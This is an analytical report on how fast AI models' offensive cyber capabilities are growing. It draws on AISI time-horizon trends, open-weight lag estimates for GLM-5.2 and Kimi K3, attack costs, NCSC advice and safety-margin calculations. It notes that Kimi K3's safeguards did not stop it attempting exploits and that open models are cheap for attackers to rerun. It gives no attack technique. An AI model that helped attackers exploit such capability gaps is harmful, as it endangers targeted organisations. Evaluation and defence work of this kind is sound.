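If the frontier horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months, and the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months gives factors between 7.6 and 5.3. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so these figures apply only if the trend continues.

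The effect of a horizon 5.9 times as long on the success rate depends on how long the tasks are. The success rate doesn't necessarily rise by the same factor, since a model that succeeds on 40% of tasks can't succeed on 236% of them.

To illustrate this, suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes an expert twice as long. If H is the 80% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

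P = 4H / (4H + t)

This gives 80% when t equals H, as it should. The table starts with Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes and applies each rate for one year. The relationship between length and odds is invented, so the percentages are only illustrative.

| Expert time for the task | Horizon of 16 minutes | 2.8 times as long (45 minutes) | 5.9 times as long (94 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% | 97% | 99% |
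| 4 hours | 21% | 43% | 61% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 7% | 14% |

On the shortest task, a year of progress hardly changes the result because the older model already succeeded nearly every time. On the 4-hour task, the success rate roughly doubles at the slower rate of progress and triples at the faster one. On the 40-hour task, the success rate rises about fivefold at the faster rate but stays low. A year-old score can therefore be almost right for easy tasks but far too low for harder ones.

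### Why the longest task limits the estimate

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

To locate a model's 80% horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. A model that solves every 12-hour task might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150, and the suite can't show which. The upper end of AISI's estimates for these two models is therefore very uncertain. Six tasks are also too few to be sure that other tasks of similar length would be as easy, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six.

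Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The cap lets AISI continue the series, but the results understate both the newest models' capabilities and the rate of progress.

AISI could add longer tasks, but if horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year, a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours would need tasks of about 70 hours a year later to work equally well. Timing one expert on each of six such tasks would take more than 400 hours of work.

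Cyber ranges can become outdated just as quickly. AISI had planned to use the Zero Energy range for several months, according to TRT Haber, but Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, said the models broke through it the first time AISI tested them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

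| Open-weight model | Similar closed models on narrow tasks | Result on cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones must be longer than seven months, because it did worse on that test than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier.

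The narrow tasks provide better evidence than the ranges. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, although the hardest level has only eight tasks. GLM-5.2 was still most similar to the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall on a range because it can't plan over a long run, rather than because it lacks the security skill for the next step.

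AISI says it made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers can also retrain those models, and Zhuo and colleagues' results with Qwen3 suggest that retraining sometimes produces more than a slight improvement. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a change that made an open model's horizon 50% longer would reduce its lag by nearly three months.

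Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower skill if the target allows repeated attempts. AISI did not use the developers' own services to run the open models, so actual costs may differ.

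A shorter lag in months may not mean that open models are closer in ability. If the frontier horizon doubles every d months, a model L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of 8 months, the frontier horizon is 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the open models'. A lag of 4 to 7 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months gives 1.8 to 2.8 times. On those figures, defenders have lost preparation time even though open models are no closer in ability. But if the frontier was already doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025, the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months gives 2.4 to 4.4 times, and open models have caught up somewhat.

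People should also check what a reported lag measures. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of about 4 to 8 months, but that figure covers AI capabilities in general, not cyber skills.

### Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 did not remain the strongest open model for long. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the first results on 23 July. Moonshot had offered the model as a service since 16 July but had not yet released the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released them.

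On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

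UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, and the estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten runs is also consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The joint assessment doesn't give the lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results as consistent with AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3 did somewhat worse just over three months later. An open model therefore probably needed more than three months to match Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but the test can't show how much more.

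UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. Someone who can't get around the US models' safeguards may therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3, even though it is much less capable.

Kimi K3 is hard to run privately because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A well-funded group could rent or buy suitable machines, but a lone attacker would probably have to use someone else's service, which might monitor its users.

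### The NCSC's advice on old risk analyses

When AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it is likely to be out of date. He gave this advice in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), as reported by Help Net Security.

The cut-off is reasonable. An analysis from December 2025 was a year old when the advice appeared. Over that year, the time horizon of frontier models would have grown to 2.8 times its length on AISI's slower trend, or 5.9 times on its faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded both trends by the spring.

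Different parts of a risk analysis go out of date at different speeds. A list of which machines hold sensitive data may still be accurate after a year if the network hasn't changed. Assumptions about how many attackers could exploit a known flaw, or how long they would need, are much more likely to be wrong. An organisation with little time should review those assumptions first.

Haigh puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 6 months, slightly less than AISI's July figure, and expects open models with Astra's cyber skills during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November, so that lag would put them between mid-March and mid-May. "During 2027" is the more cautious forecast, since AISI said in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps.

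The defences Haigh recommends include removing unnecessary internet access, fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, monitoring continuously and replacing old systems that nobody can maintain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he acknowledges that none of this advice is new but says it has become more urgent. Most of these steps would be worthwhile even if AI progress slowed, so an organisation doesn't need to know the exact doubling time before it starts.

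### A human study tied to one model

Some questions require human participants, and studies that use them are slow. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) includes a study of how much Llama 3 405B, Meta's open-weight model, helps people carry out attacks. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise.

Each participant first attempted a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then a different one of similar difficulty with both internet access and Llama 3. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

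The comparison with internet access is a strength, because real attackers can search the web. But everyone used the model second, so the results could also reflect practice, tiredness or a difference between the two challenges. With 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Even if the Llama 3 result was right, it applies to help from a 2024 model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that later models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A model that can do half of these tasks alone could plausibly help a novice more than Llama 3 did.

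Recent tests of autonomous agents don't fill this gap. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A person might get a model past a step where it would otherwise stall, so an agent's score can understate what the two could do together.

Researchers could keep such studies useful for longer by planning to repeat them. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier horizon would grow about 2.4-fold during a human study that takes six months from recruitment to publication. Results from a group without AI should go out of date more slowly, so researchers could keep them for a while and recruit new participants to use each new model on the same challenges.

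### Retesting rules and safety margins

Developers have used both events and elapsed time in their safety policies to decide when to test again. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models before external release, updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and changes in how the company offers a model, such as publishing its weights.

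Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the thresholds at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

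The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with an exception for models whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. The exception saves pointless work, but outsiders may have found better ways to use the same model since the last report.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for weak elicitation, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A trend can help estimate the allowance for later improvements. Suppose a government wants to act before any model reaches a horizon of 8 hours. It tests the frontier every six months, and each test takes a month to produce results, so up to seven months can pass between one test and the results of the next. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon could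 grow 2.8-fold in that time, so the government would need to act when a test shows a horizon of about 2.9 hours. At a doubling time of 8 months, it could wait until about 4.4 hours.

This calculation applies to the frontier, where new models keep appearing. A developer setting a margin for one released model has to allow instead for better agents, larger budgets and further training, and those gains don't follow AISI's trend.
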